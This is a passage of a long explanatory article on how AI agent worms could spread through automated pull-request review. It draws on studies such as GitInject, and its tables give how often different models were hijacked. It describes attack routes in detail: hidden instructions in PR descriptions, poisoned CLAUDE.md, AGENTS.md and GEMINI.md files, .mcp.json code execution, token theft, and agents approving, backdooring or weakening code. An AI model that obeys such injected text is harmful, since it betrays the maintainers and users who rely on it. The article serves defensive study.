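# AI agent worms in open-source code review and pull-request automation

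## Worms, prompt injection and automated code review

An AI agent worm is an attack that takes control of an AI agent working on one software project and uses that agent, or its access, to reach the agents of other projects. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools such as a command shell or the GitHub interface. Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and receive proposed changes from strangers there, and some now have an agent read the changes first. In *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, published on 5 March 2026, the free-software developer Christine Lemmer-Webber predicted that this practice would soon produce a worm.

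Two recent events prompted the post. An attacker had tampered with the package of Cline, a coding agent, so that it installed a second agent on about 4,000 machines, and something called hackerbot-claw had attacked other projects' automation. Lemmer-Webber considered the Cline compromise the first real hint of a worm, but not a worm itself. She predicted that the first major AI agent worm would start in an open-source project that uses automated pull request review or code generation, either on the hosting site or on a developer's machine. It would use local credentials to spread to other projects. Its behaviour would vary, probably with a different technique on each outgoing attack, which would make it harder to detect than an ordinary worm.

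She added that such a worm, once started, would probably plant backdoors in many systems whose owners had never chosen to use AI agents, and she advised open-source developers not to rely on agents for coding or review. Her four predictions are specific enough to check separately, and an attack can match some but not others. However, "months away, if that" is an imprecise deadline, and two incidents are limited evidence for a forecast.

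### What makes an attack a worm

A worm is an attack in which each infection causes the next without the attacker acting again. The classic example dates from November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that entered Unix machines by exploiting flaws in their network services, guessing passwords, and using trust relationships between machines. Each infected machine then searched for others to infect, with no further action from Morris. Copies also accumulated on the same machines until many became unusable, which he had not intended.

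By this definition, an attacker who sends the same malicious change to five hundred projects is running a campaign, not a worm, even if a script does all the work. That attack ends if someone shuts down the script. Catching the attacker does not stop a worm, because the infected machines or projects keep spreading it.

People now use "AI worm" to mean at least three things. One is a self-copying instruction, which is text that makes an agent copy that text to a place where another agent will read it. The language model does the copying, so the attack doesn't need a malicious program.

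Another is the credential worm that plants instructions for agents. A credential worm is malware that steals access tokens and uses them to write itself into more repositories or packages. Ordinary code still does the copying, but this newer kind also leaves text or settings for coding agents, so an agent that later opens the project may trigger the malware again.

The name also covers attacks that an agent plans and runs. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes a prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge. The researchers tested it in 15 seven-day runs on an isolated network of 33 machines with known weaknesses. The worm used a small, freely available language model to examine each target and find a way in. On average it spread to 20.4 machines, although only 44% of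 its break-in attempts succeeded. It ran the model on the machines it had taken over, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing an account. Older worms were much less flexible. WannaCry depended on one flaw in Windows file sharing, which organisations could patch, according to TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. Trevor Horwitz, a security officer whom TechTarget interviewed, doubted that the result would soon carry over to real company networks, which are messier and better monitored than a test network.

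Lemmer-Webber's predictions match several of these. A credential worm spreads through local credentials, and it can do so by running the same code each time. Switching techniques from one attack to the next fits an agent that plans its own attacks. Starting from a review agent points to prompt injection, and possibly to a self-copying instruction. The evidence behind the label is just as mixed. Some comes from laboratory demonstrations such as the Toronto worm, some from attempts that researchers have found in the wild, and some from attacks that did damage. A laboratory demonstration can show that a mechanism works, but not that anyone has used it.

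### One pull request, from fork to comment

Suppose a stranger notices that a small date-handling library gets leap years wrong. The library's code is in a repository, a folder of files together with the history of every change to them. The stranger might begin by filing an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Any GitHub account can usually do this on a public project. Some projects run a triage agent that labels, sorts or deduplicates new issues as they arrive, so the agent reads text written by an outsider.

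To fix the bug, the stranger makes a fork, a personal copy of the repository that they can change freely but that gives them no rights over the original. When the fix is ready, they open a pull request, which proposes that the maintainers merge the change. The stranger writes everything new in the pull request, including the code, the code comments, the title and the description. Nakibly and Babo explain in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) that GitHub never displays certain parts of a description, such as comments in the markup language HTML, but most agents receive the full raw text. An agent may therefore read text that the maintainers don't see.

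Opening the pull request is an event that can start a workflow, which is a file where the maintainers list the steps GitHub should run automatically and the events that trigger them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that these steps used to be fixed commands, written by maintainers, that did the same thing every time. Now one of the steps may start an agent.

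A workflow's trigger largely determines what is exposed to an outsider's text. GitHub withholds the repository's secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from a workflow that a fork sets off under the `pull_request` trigger, but makes them available under `pull_request_target`. A review agent usually needs at least one secret, the key to its model provider's service, so projects that want automatic review of outside contributions have a reason to pick the riskier trigger. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study that ran real review workflows in throwaway repositories, calls it the natural choice for such projects. A project can instead require a maintainer to approve each run before it starts, but this gives up some of the automation.

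GitHub then starts a continuous integration (CI) runner, a temporary machine that runs the project's automated checks on each change. A checkout step copies the project onto the runner as it would look with the pull request merged, so the maintainers' files and the stranger's files are in the same folder.

The workflow also receives a repository token, the credential that lets a program read or change the repository. Depending on the settings, the token may allow only reading code and posting comments, or also approving pull requests and writing new code. The outsider never holds this token, but the agent does, or at least runs on a machine where the token is available.

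Then the agent starts, and it reads in a particular order. It begins with the agent instruction file, a file with a name like CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md that carries guidance from the project's owner: how to run the tests, which conventions to follow, what a reviewer should look for. Isbarov and colleagues found that the command-line agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all loaded this file as trusted guidance before they processed any of the pull request's content. In the workflows they tested, the copy on the runner was the one from the pull request. If the stranger had edited the file, the agent received a stranger's text as the owner's instructions. (They reported their findings to the providers, who may have changed this behaviour since.)

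After the instruction file, the agent reads the maintainers' request for a review and the pull request itself. Many agents then open other files or run commands. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes a review agent that also reads linked issues and pull requests and keeps a memory between reviews, so text that an outsider wrote elsewhere or earlier can also enter the review.

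Normally, the agent notices that the leap-year fix has no test and uses the token to post a comment on the pull request asking for one. The comment appears under the name of the project's bot, and anyone who can see the project can read it, including other agents. A maintainer then decides whether to merge the change. Once it is merged, its files become part of the project, and the coding agent of every developer who works on the library will read them as project files.

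Nakibly and Babo contrast issues and pull requests with a README, the page that introduces a project to visitors. Maintainers write the README and visitors' agents read it, so an attack placed there affects the project's users. But anyone can write issues and pull requests, and the maintainers' own agents read them with the maintainers' permissions.

### Why a stranger's text can steer the agent

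Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent reads as data, so that the agent follows them. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. According to Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model cannot reliably use an instruction's source to decide how much weight to give it.

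These models are useful because they follow instructions written in plain language, but this also makes them vulnerable, since a pull request can contain such instructions too. Developers can reduce the risk by marking which text comes from the operator and training the model to favour it. Isbarov and colleagues observe that the most advanced models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description. But this resistance is a learned tendency that nothing outside the model enforces, and the output can vary between runs on the same input. Willison is scornful of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until one gets through.

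He also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and gets a model to produce something its developer forbids. When someone uses prompt injection against a review agent, the victims are the maintainers who run the agent, and they may never see the injected text. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that holds authority from one party and misuses it at the prompting of another. Lemmer-Webber thinks agents are confused deputies by nature because they mix together whatever authority anyone gives them, so she expects sandboxes to be of limited help.

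Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through injected instructions: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside. If any one is missing, the theft fails. A review agent on a public project can easily meet all three. It has access to the token and any secrets in the workflow, and it reads pull requests, which are untrusted content. It doesn't need an internet connection to send data out, because its job is to post public comments.

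The three conditions describe data theft, but a review agent can do harm without leaking anything. Isbarov and colleagues also tested attacks meant only to make the agent overlook a flaw in the submitted code. These attacks need only a maintainer who relies on the agent's verdict, not access to secrets or a way to send data out. A worm has to get a copy of itself written where another agent will read it, so write permission matters more than access to private data.

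### How many projects run such agents

Isbarov and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that reference the Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for running its agent in a workflow. About 2,200 files referenced OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 referenced Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these files may never run, and some do jobs other than review.

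*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched the workflow histories of about 196,000 active repositories with at least 300 commits (recorded changes) each. It found AI agent workflows in 6,345 of them, or roughly 3%, and 4,598 still had one in early October 2026. Of the current workflows, 38.4% appeared to be for review, 34.4% for triage and only 5.7% for writing code. An estimated 44% of the repositories that adopted agent workflows no longer had any after a year.

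The two counts leave out different workflows. A search for three actions by name misses agents that projects start with a direct command or through GitHub's own Agentic Workflows system. As these methods became more common, the share of newly added agent workflows built on vendors' ready-made actions fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The census leaves out small and inactive repositories.

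Wang and colleagues collected 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, but they searched for a broad class of AI-assisted actions, many of which only return text. *Loop Engineering* (2026) confirmed triggers that start an agent in only 242 of 36,487 repositories, after its last author checked candidate files individually. Because the studies use such different definitions and samples, their figures cannot show a trend. A few per cent of established, active projects is a reasonable estimate.

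These counts exclude review agents that a vendor hosts as a service, which need no workflow file in the repository and handle far more reviews. GitHub says its Copilot reviewer has done 60 million reviews and accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, with over 12,000 organisations running it on every pull request. These self-reported figures do not separate open-source projects from company code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) used public data to attribute about 4.1 million review events between January 2024 and April 2026 to twelve agents, including Copilot, CodeRabbit, Gemini Code Assist, Codex, Amazon Q and Devin. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* shows the reviewers from Google, OpenAI and Cursor, which rank below the leaders, trading places from quarter to quarter.

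Pull requests both written and reviewed by agents are particularly relevant to worms. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, of which 248,641, or 8.8%, had received at least one review from an agent. In 45,269 cases the reviewer was a different product from the author, and the median wait for a first review in these cases was 1.2 minutes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among agent-written pull requests in popular repositories that got any review, 58.77% were reviewed only by agents. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so some of these had human readers too. Agent review of agent-written code is also getting easier to set up. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent, where an organisation's policy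 allows it.

Strangers can trigger far fewer of these agents. In the census by Ogenrwot and colleagues, 85% of the workflows started by issues or comments restricted who could trigger them. But only 55% of the 327 workflows that used `pull_request_target`, the trigger that exposes secrets, had such a restriction, which leaves around 150 in the whole sample without one. Ogenrwot and colleagues inferred these restrictions from the files and do not present them as a security verdict. Wang and colleagues looked for exploitable flaws directly and confirmed 496 in their 13,392 workflows. The number of workflows open to strangers is therefore probably in the hundreds or low thousands, much smaller than the number of agents, and some belong to projects whose code many others depend on.

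### From one agent to the next

An attack that gets through one of these entry points is a break-in. To become a worm, it must complete four steps. First, the outsider's text must override the maintainers' instructions, so that the agent does what the attacker wants. Second, the attack must change the repository, for instance by having the agent approve bad code, commit it, or write new guidance into a file that agents load. Third, that change must include the payload, meaning the instructions or code that the attacker wants carried out or reproduced, in a place where an agent will read it again. Fourth, a different agent with a different token must pick up the copy in another project, without the attacker delivering it there.

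Stolen credentials can shorten this path. Many maintainers work on several projects, and a token with write access to all of them lets malware copy itself into each one directly, without steering an agent there. Lemmer-Webber had this route in mind in her third prediction.

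## How outside text takes control of a reviewing agent

A pull request gives an outsider two ways to override the maintainers' instructions. The attacker can write instructions into text that the agent reads while reviewing, such as the description, or add an agent instruction file to the proposed change. In live tests of both, the same instruction usually failed in the description and worked in the file.

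### Descriptions, comments and instruction files

Instructions in a description or comment reach the model directly. Microsoft (2026) describes the same pattern across vendors, in which the workflow puts text from GitHub, including text from strangers, into the model's prompt and then acts on the model's output.

An attacker can write the instruction openly or hide it from human readers in an HTML comment. Nakibly and Babo found that attackers typically put a short bug report or a typo fix above the hidden instruction, so the post looks ordinary to a maintainer. They also describe earlier demonstrations in which researchers extracted credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot agents using only pull request titles and issue comments.

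An attacker can add or edit an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md, in a pull request. The maintainers don't need to merge the pull request, because the checkout step puts the file on the runner. According to Isbarov and colleagues, Anthropic's action prompts the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, Google's Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and OpenAI's Codex CLI searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md.

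In an earlier study, researchers planted instructions in the rule files that the code editor Cursor and GitHub Copilot load, and got the assistants to run malicious commands in up to 84% of cases. Isbarov and colleagues point out that in that setting a developer is present and the project has already adopted the file. In an automated review, nobody is watching, and the file comes from the contribution under review.

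Some settings files are dangerous even if the model follows no instructions at all. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack through `.mcp.json`, a file that lists helper programs for the agent to start. Claude Code Action loaded this file from the pull request's branch and enabled every program listed in it. According to *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, this let an outsider run code on the runner and take the workflow's secrets once the action started.

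GitHub's main protection against malicious pull requests, the `pull_request` trigger, covers less than it used to because a reviewing agent already runs with whatever access the maintainers gave it, and an outsider needs only text to influence it. Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakens the protection for the repository token and the agent's verdict, although an attacker still can't get the model provider's key unless the project uses `pull_request_target`.

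### How GitInject tests an agent

Isbarov and colleagues first published their testing program, GitInject, in June 2026 and revised it later that year. For each run, GitInject creates a new public GitHub repository and adds a review or triage workflow, source code and the necessary secrets. It then inserts the attack and opens a pull request or an issue to trigger the workflow. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository they attacked, so all the results are laboratory demonstrations.

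The researchers tested five workflows from four providers. Two used Anthropic's agent, one to review pull requests and the other to triage issues. The other three used OpenAI's Codex reviewer, Google's Gemini assistant, and an assistant from Cline. The researchers changed one trigger but otherwise used the workflows as the vendors publish them.

Six of the eleven attacks use an instruction file. For each of Claude, Codex and Gemini, one attack tries to steal a credential and another tries to make the reviewer overlook a flaw in the submitted code. The other five attacks use the text of a pull request or issue. They try to steal a token through a description or an issue, get an undeserved approval, list the owner's private repositories, or run up the owner's bill with the model provider.

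GitInject used fixed rules to check most attack outcomes, because they leave a trace on GitHub, such as a token in a public comment. Attacks that make the reviewer miss a flaw leave no such trace, so a language model judged those reviews and the researchers checked every reported verdict themselves. They also ran the reviewer without the attack to confirm that it would normally find the flaw.

The researchers counted 23 combinations in which an attack applied to a workflow, and the attack succeeded against at least one model in 15 of them. Each provider's workflow was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity.

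### Results by model

The table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. The researchers ran each attack five times, and on GitHub it either worked every time or never did.

| Model | Instructions in a description or issue | Instructions in an agent instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
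| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack placed in a description or issue. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, leaked the token and gave the undeserved approval. The two Gemini Flash models did not leak their credentials but accepted a made-up internal notice telling them to approve the change.

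Seven of the nine models followed both attacks in an instruction file. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, each the newest model tested from its company, followed neither. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model tested, followed both. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that maintainers cannot count on the next model release to fix the problem.

The table leaves out two kinds of attack. In the first, an issue asked Cline's assistant, running on GPT-4o mini, for a supposedly routine diagnosis, and the assistant listed the owner's private repositories. Anyone who could comment on the project could trigger the assistant. The second, which does not help an attack spread, used a very long pull request description to make the agent do expensive work. It succeeded against every workflow the researchers tried it on, and one such pull request cost the owner about $1.11, or $0.32 if the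 model refused.

### The same instruction in two places

To rule out the possibility that models followed the instruction files simply because their text was more persuasive, Isbarov and colleagues placed an identical instruction first in the description and then in the instruction file, keeping the model and workflow the same. They tested two instructions on each of the seven models that had followed an instruction file. In ten of the fourteen comparisons, the instruction failed in the description and succeeded in the file. In the other four, it succeeded in both places.

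The clearest case involved the secret key that Gemini CLI uses to access Google's models. The program hides this key from the commands the agent runs. On each of the three Gemini models, an instruction to recover the key another way failed in all five runs when it came from the description and succeeded in all five when it came from GEMINI.md.

The exact wording mattered little. The researchers tested two attacks in both CLAUDE.md and the description. For each attack in each place, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten new versions, and they ran each version once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty versions in CLAUDE.md worked, and all twenty in the description failed.

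These comparisons show that part of the fault lies in the harness, the surrounding software that decides what the model reads and how much authority the text carries. The model can refuse a suspicious request in a description, but the harness loads a stranger's file as the owner's guidance before the model reads it. The model then has no reliable way to tell that a stranger wrote the file. An instruction to ignore certain files or leave some checks to another team isn't obviously malicious, because a project's owner might well give it.

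But the model matters too, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 received the same files through the same harnesses and did not comply. The file's name, its place in the prompt, and the harness's explicit instruction to follow it all change together, so the comparisons don't show which of them makes the difference.

This trust is hard to remove because the agent has to learn a project's real conventions, and Isbarov and colleagues note that an instruction file would be of little use if the agent could ignore it. During the study, the range of files with this authority also grew from Markdown text files to include custom commands and custom tools, which the researchers did not test.

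A model doesn't necessarily follow everything in a file, even if it treats the file as authoritative. For *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) wrote malicious instruction files meant to make coding agents produce insecure code. The change in the share of secure results ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents. The files in *GitInject* contained instructions for one specific action or omission, which may be easier to obtain than generally worse programming.

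An agent's resistance may also depend on how harmful the request looks. *Bad Memory* (2026) studied instructions planted in files that agents keep between sessions. When instructions to steal credentials were planted in its main instruction file, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed them. It still complied 18.3% of the time overall, apparently because it often followed a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card. An attacker might therefore succeed more often against this model by asking it to copy a harmless-looking line than by asking for a password.

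### GitLab and Hugging Face

This weakness can affect any system that copies an outsider's file to a place where the agent loads its guidance, not just GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data that also accepts pull requests. One attack stole a token and the other made the reviewer miss a flaw. When the instructions were in CLAUDE.md, both attacks succeeded in all five runs on all three sites.

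Instructions in the description failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the missed-flaw attack succeeded in one. The researchers suspect that their Hugging Face agent did not separate the description from the owner's configuration, but they did not examine it closely enough to confirm this. If they are right, a badly built harness can allow attacks that the same model resisted on other platforms.

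The researchers wrote the workflows for these two sites themselves, so the results provide little evidence about GitLab's own AI products or other automation systems such as Jenkins.

### Why simulated tests mislead

Most tests of prompt injection use simulated tools. When the model issues a command, the test program returns a made-up result instead of running it. This is quick and safe, but a simulation may lack details that determine whether an attack works on a real runner.

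Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task live and compared the results with the verdicts of three such tests, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Fourteen of the attacks worked. AgentDojo identified four of them and missed the other ten, or 71.4%. It also predicted success for eight attacks that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed every attack that succeeded. Because most attacks did fail, they still agreed with the live results in 79.7% of cases, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo.

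Many of the misses occur because GitHub's checkout step can leave a copy of the repository token on the runner, while a simulated runner has no such copy. When the model follows the injected instruction and looks for the token, the simulated tool finds nothing, so the test records a failed attack even though the model did what the attacker wanted. The false alarms occur when the real runner hides a value or blocks an outside connection and the simulation doesn't.

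GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack. One idea the researchers got from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was to put instructions in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs failed tests would read them. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account, and the agent published unreviewed code under an existing release label. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's fork, the repair workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks for. In a simulation, this would have looked like a serious vulnerability, even though outsiders could not use it.

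The 71.4% figure applies to a small set of attacks that the researchers assembled to study this problem. Six of the ten underlying tasks depend on things that exist only on a real runner, so AgentDojo would probably miss fewer attacks in the settings it was designed for. A simulation that included those things would also miss fewer.

### Limits, patches and newer models

GitInject covers only fully automated review, in which a contribution starts the agent without anyone's approval. A maintainer can stop all of these attacks by withholding approval, but the risk returns if the maintainer approves a run without noticing the malicious text. Workflow settings can also block some of the attacks, but they limit what the agent can do.

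The workflow's trigger also limits who could carry out these attacks, because it affects whether pull requests from forks can access the model key. Isbarov and colleagues switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target` so that these pull requests could access its secrets, an option that Google documents with a security warning. The Claude and Codex reviewers kept the `pull_request` trigger, which normally withholds the key from forks. On a project with these default settings, the agent might never start for a stranger's pull request.

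Five runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. An attack that succeeds 43% of the time would still fail all five runs about 6% of the time, so the researchers treat zero successes in five as compatible with any rate up to 43.4%. They treat five successes in five as compatible with a rate as low as 56.6%. An attacker can open many pull requests, so even a success rate well below 43% would be useful.

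GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 resisted every pull request description in GitInject, but both obeyed some prompt injections in *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a set of automated attacks on agents. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 obeyed 23.3% of standard injections, and Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 16.7%. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic and Google have changed how their agents load settings, so some of GitInject's results may be out of date. Version 1.0.74 of Anthropic's action restores the `.claude/` settings folder and `.mcp.json` from the project's own branch before the agent starts, according to OSV. Google announced a change to how Gemini CLI decides which folders to trust in unattended runs, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an advisory dated 24 April. Earlier versions automatically trusted the folder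 they were working in when loading settings. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* describes this as potentially risky for workflows that review outsiders' pull requests. These descriptions do not make clear whether the agents still treat a stranger's CLAUDE.md or GEMINI.md as the owner's guidance.

Newer models have mostly resisted instructions hidden in issues and pull requests. Nakibly and Babo collected 43 real attacks from GitHub and replayed them against five models released after those in GitInject's table: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They counted an attack as successful only if the model took the attacker's action when the hidden text was present but not when it was removed. Four models never complied, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied at least partly with eight attacks, or 19%.

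Seven of those eight were aimed at triage agents. Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to dictate the agent's verdict, but only four of the nineteen that tried to steal secrets. Projects have good reason to use a small, fast model for an agent that runs on every new issue, so this weakness matters more than one would expect from the average across the five models. Resisting attacks sometimes meant leaving the legitimate work undone as well, since Sonnet 5.5 returned no answer in 16 of the 43 cases and Opus 5.5 in 22.

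This replay also used simulated tools and recorded only each model's first response. It can show that a model tried to carry out an instruction, but not whether a real runner would have let it succeed or whether a longer attack would have worked. It did not test instruction files, where GitInject's attacks had worked best, and there appears to be no comparable published test of these files on the newer models.

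### How the user's request changes the risk

The request the user or maintainer gives the agent also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied the request. They planted malicious code in copies of 20 real open-source projects and asked an agent to do ordinary work in them. An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the code and a secret reached a server the researchers controlled. The agent only had to run a file it should have distrusted; it did not have to follow a written instruction from the attacker.

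The main experiment consisted of 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4. It combined four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of additional guidance and two ways of hiding the code. The success rate depended mostly on the task:

| Task given to the agent | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
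| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the agent had to run the tests as when it had to fix a bug. The malicious code was in a test file in both cases, so its location does not explain the difference. An agent told to run the tests has a direct reason to run the poisoned file, while one fixing a bug inspects and changes selected code and may never run it.

The agent was also less cautious with test files than with installation files. Among runs in which it read the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% when the task was to run tests and 26.4% when the task was to install the project. The agent warned the user in 11.3% and 35.7% of these runs, respectively. Zhu and colleagues think the agent treats an installation file as something to check and a test file as something to execute. But each task used a different poisoned file, so the task may not explain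 the whole gap.

The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests reduced the attack success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%, but not because the agent became more careful. In one example the researchers examined, the agent ran two test commands instead of six and stopped before it reached the malicious code. Requests full of typos seemed to make attacks slightly more successful and warnings rarer, but that difference could be due to chance.

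Explicit security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. Many warnings came during or after the theft. A maintainer who adds "be careful with untrusted code" to the guidance may therefore learn about more attacks without preventing them.

Zhu and colleagues found the same ordering with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and running the tests was always the riskiest task. The Claude Code combination was the most resistant. All the agents could act without asking for permission, so the rates would probably be lower where a person approves each command.

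An automated reviewer is more exposed when maintainers ask it to run a change's tests as well as read the change. GPT-5.4 followed none of the written instructions in GitInject's table, yet it ran the planted code in almost half of the test-running tasks here. Ordinary automated checks also run strangers' tests, but a project can keep credentials out of those checks more easily than it can withhold them from an agent that needs a model key and permission to post its review.

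## How a hijacked agent puts malicious code into a repository

After hijacking an agent, the attacker still needs a way to change the project. The attacker can have the agent write a harmful change, have it overlook or approve one that the attacker wrote, or have it leak a credential that the attacker then uses to make the change directly. Each route depends on different permissions.

| Route | What the agent must be able to do | What has to happen next |
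|---|---|---|
| The agent writes the harmful change | Write to the repository, or open a pull request | If the agent can only open a pull request, someone must merge it |
| The agent overlooks or approves a harmful change | Read the change and post a review | A maintainer relies on the review, or the agent has permission to merge and does so |
| The agent leaks a credential | Reach the credential and post text where the attacker can read it | The attacker uses the credential before it expires, and the credential must allow writing |

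An agent that can only read code and post comments has enough access to let a bad change through. The success rates below all come from laboratory tests.

### Agents that write the change

*Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), a post by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates a simple version of this route. An attacker files an issue on an open-source project, and a maintainer assigns it to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. While working on the issue, Copilot inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the software. The attacker needs no access to the repository because Copilot already has enough to make the change. Copilot normally submits its work as a pull request, which a maintainer still has to merge.

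In *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), coding agents carried out harmful actions requested in issues in 2,776 of 4,176 runs, or 66.5%. The study tested six combinations of agent and model, using Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Singh, Yang and Chen generated 696 malicious issues from six legitimate ones in two Python projects, SymPy and requests, according to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*. They gave every malicious issue to all six combinations.

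The rate depended heavily on the action. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), a blog post about the study, gives this breakdown:

| What the malicious issue asked for | Runs in which the agent did it |
|---|---|
| Install a package that the attacker controls | 96.6% |
| Weaken the rules in an agent instruction file | 84.7% |
| Leave behind a script that runs again later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

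Weakening an instruction file is the most relevant of these to a worm, because files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are part of the repository. If the maintainers merge the edit, later agents will load it as the owner's guidance. Installing a package affects the machine immediately, but it changes the project only if the agent also adds the package to its dependencies.

Daniel Vaughan reports that GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the harmful request in 84.8% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 41.1%. Singh and colleagues found that almost all the refusals came from the models rather than the agents' surrounding software. A maintainer who relies on an agent product's built-in protections may therefore be relying mostly on its model.

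These percentages are less precise than one would expect from 4,176 runs. The researchers delivered the malicious instructions in six ways, including issue text, comments and PDF attachments, and five of the six had the same success rate, 72.2%, so many of the 696 versions were probably near-repeats of the same test. Promptfoo also cautions that the study used a single task prompt and does not represent the range of issues that real projects receive.

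None of this measures how often an agent will write malicious code into a project's source files. A small experiment in an older study, *Your AI, My Shell*, comes closer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in the rule files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot load, then asked the agents to tidy up a project's code. They wrote 314 payloads covering 70 known attack techniques and tried them on five open-source projects. Both products could run commands without asking the developer first.

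In the main experiment, the researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose. In Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses the model itself, between 66.9% and 84.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the project, so the frequently quoted figure of 84% is Cursor's highest result. On the one project where the researchers compared the two products, attacks on Copilot succeeded less often, at 52.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Partly completed attacks also counted as successes, but 89.6% of the successful attacks in a sample checked by hand had run in full.

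Liu and colleagues then asked whether blocking the agent's access to the terminal would stop these attacks. They changed the instruction so that the agent would write the harmful commands into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the file contained malicious code from the payload. That code would run whenever a developer ran the program, so requiring a person to approve each of the agent's commands would not have prevented it. The experiment covered only one project and used models from 2025.

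The developer's request made little difference in this study. For each of five requests, between 15 and 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. But Zhu and colleagues found that the task could change the success rate fivefold. The results probably differ because Cursor found and read the poisoned rule file whatever the developer asked for, while Zhu and colleagues' attack worked only if the agent ran a particular file.

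Isbarov and colleagues found that GitInject's test-repair attack also produced insecure code. In all five runs, the agent wrote a missing function with a security flaw. An outsider could not trigger this attack.

### Agents that run code hidden in the project

Sometimes an agent makes a harmful change by running code that someone has hidden in the project, rather than by writing the change itself. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou et al., 2026) describes a program that automates this kind of attack. The program identifies code that an agent will run during an ordinary task, hides a payload there, and tests the result on the agent. If the agent notices the payload, the program tries another disguise.

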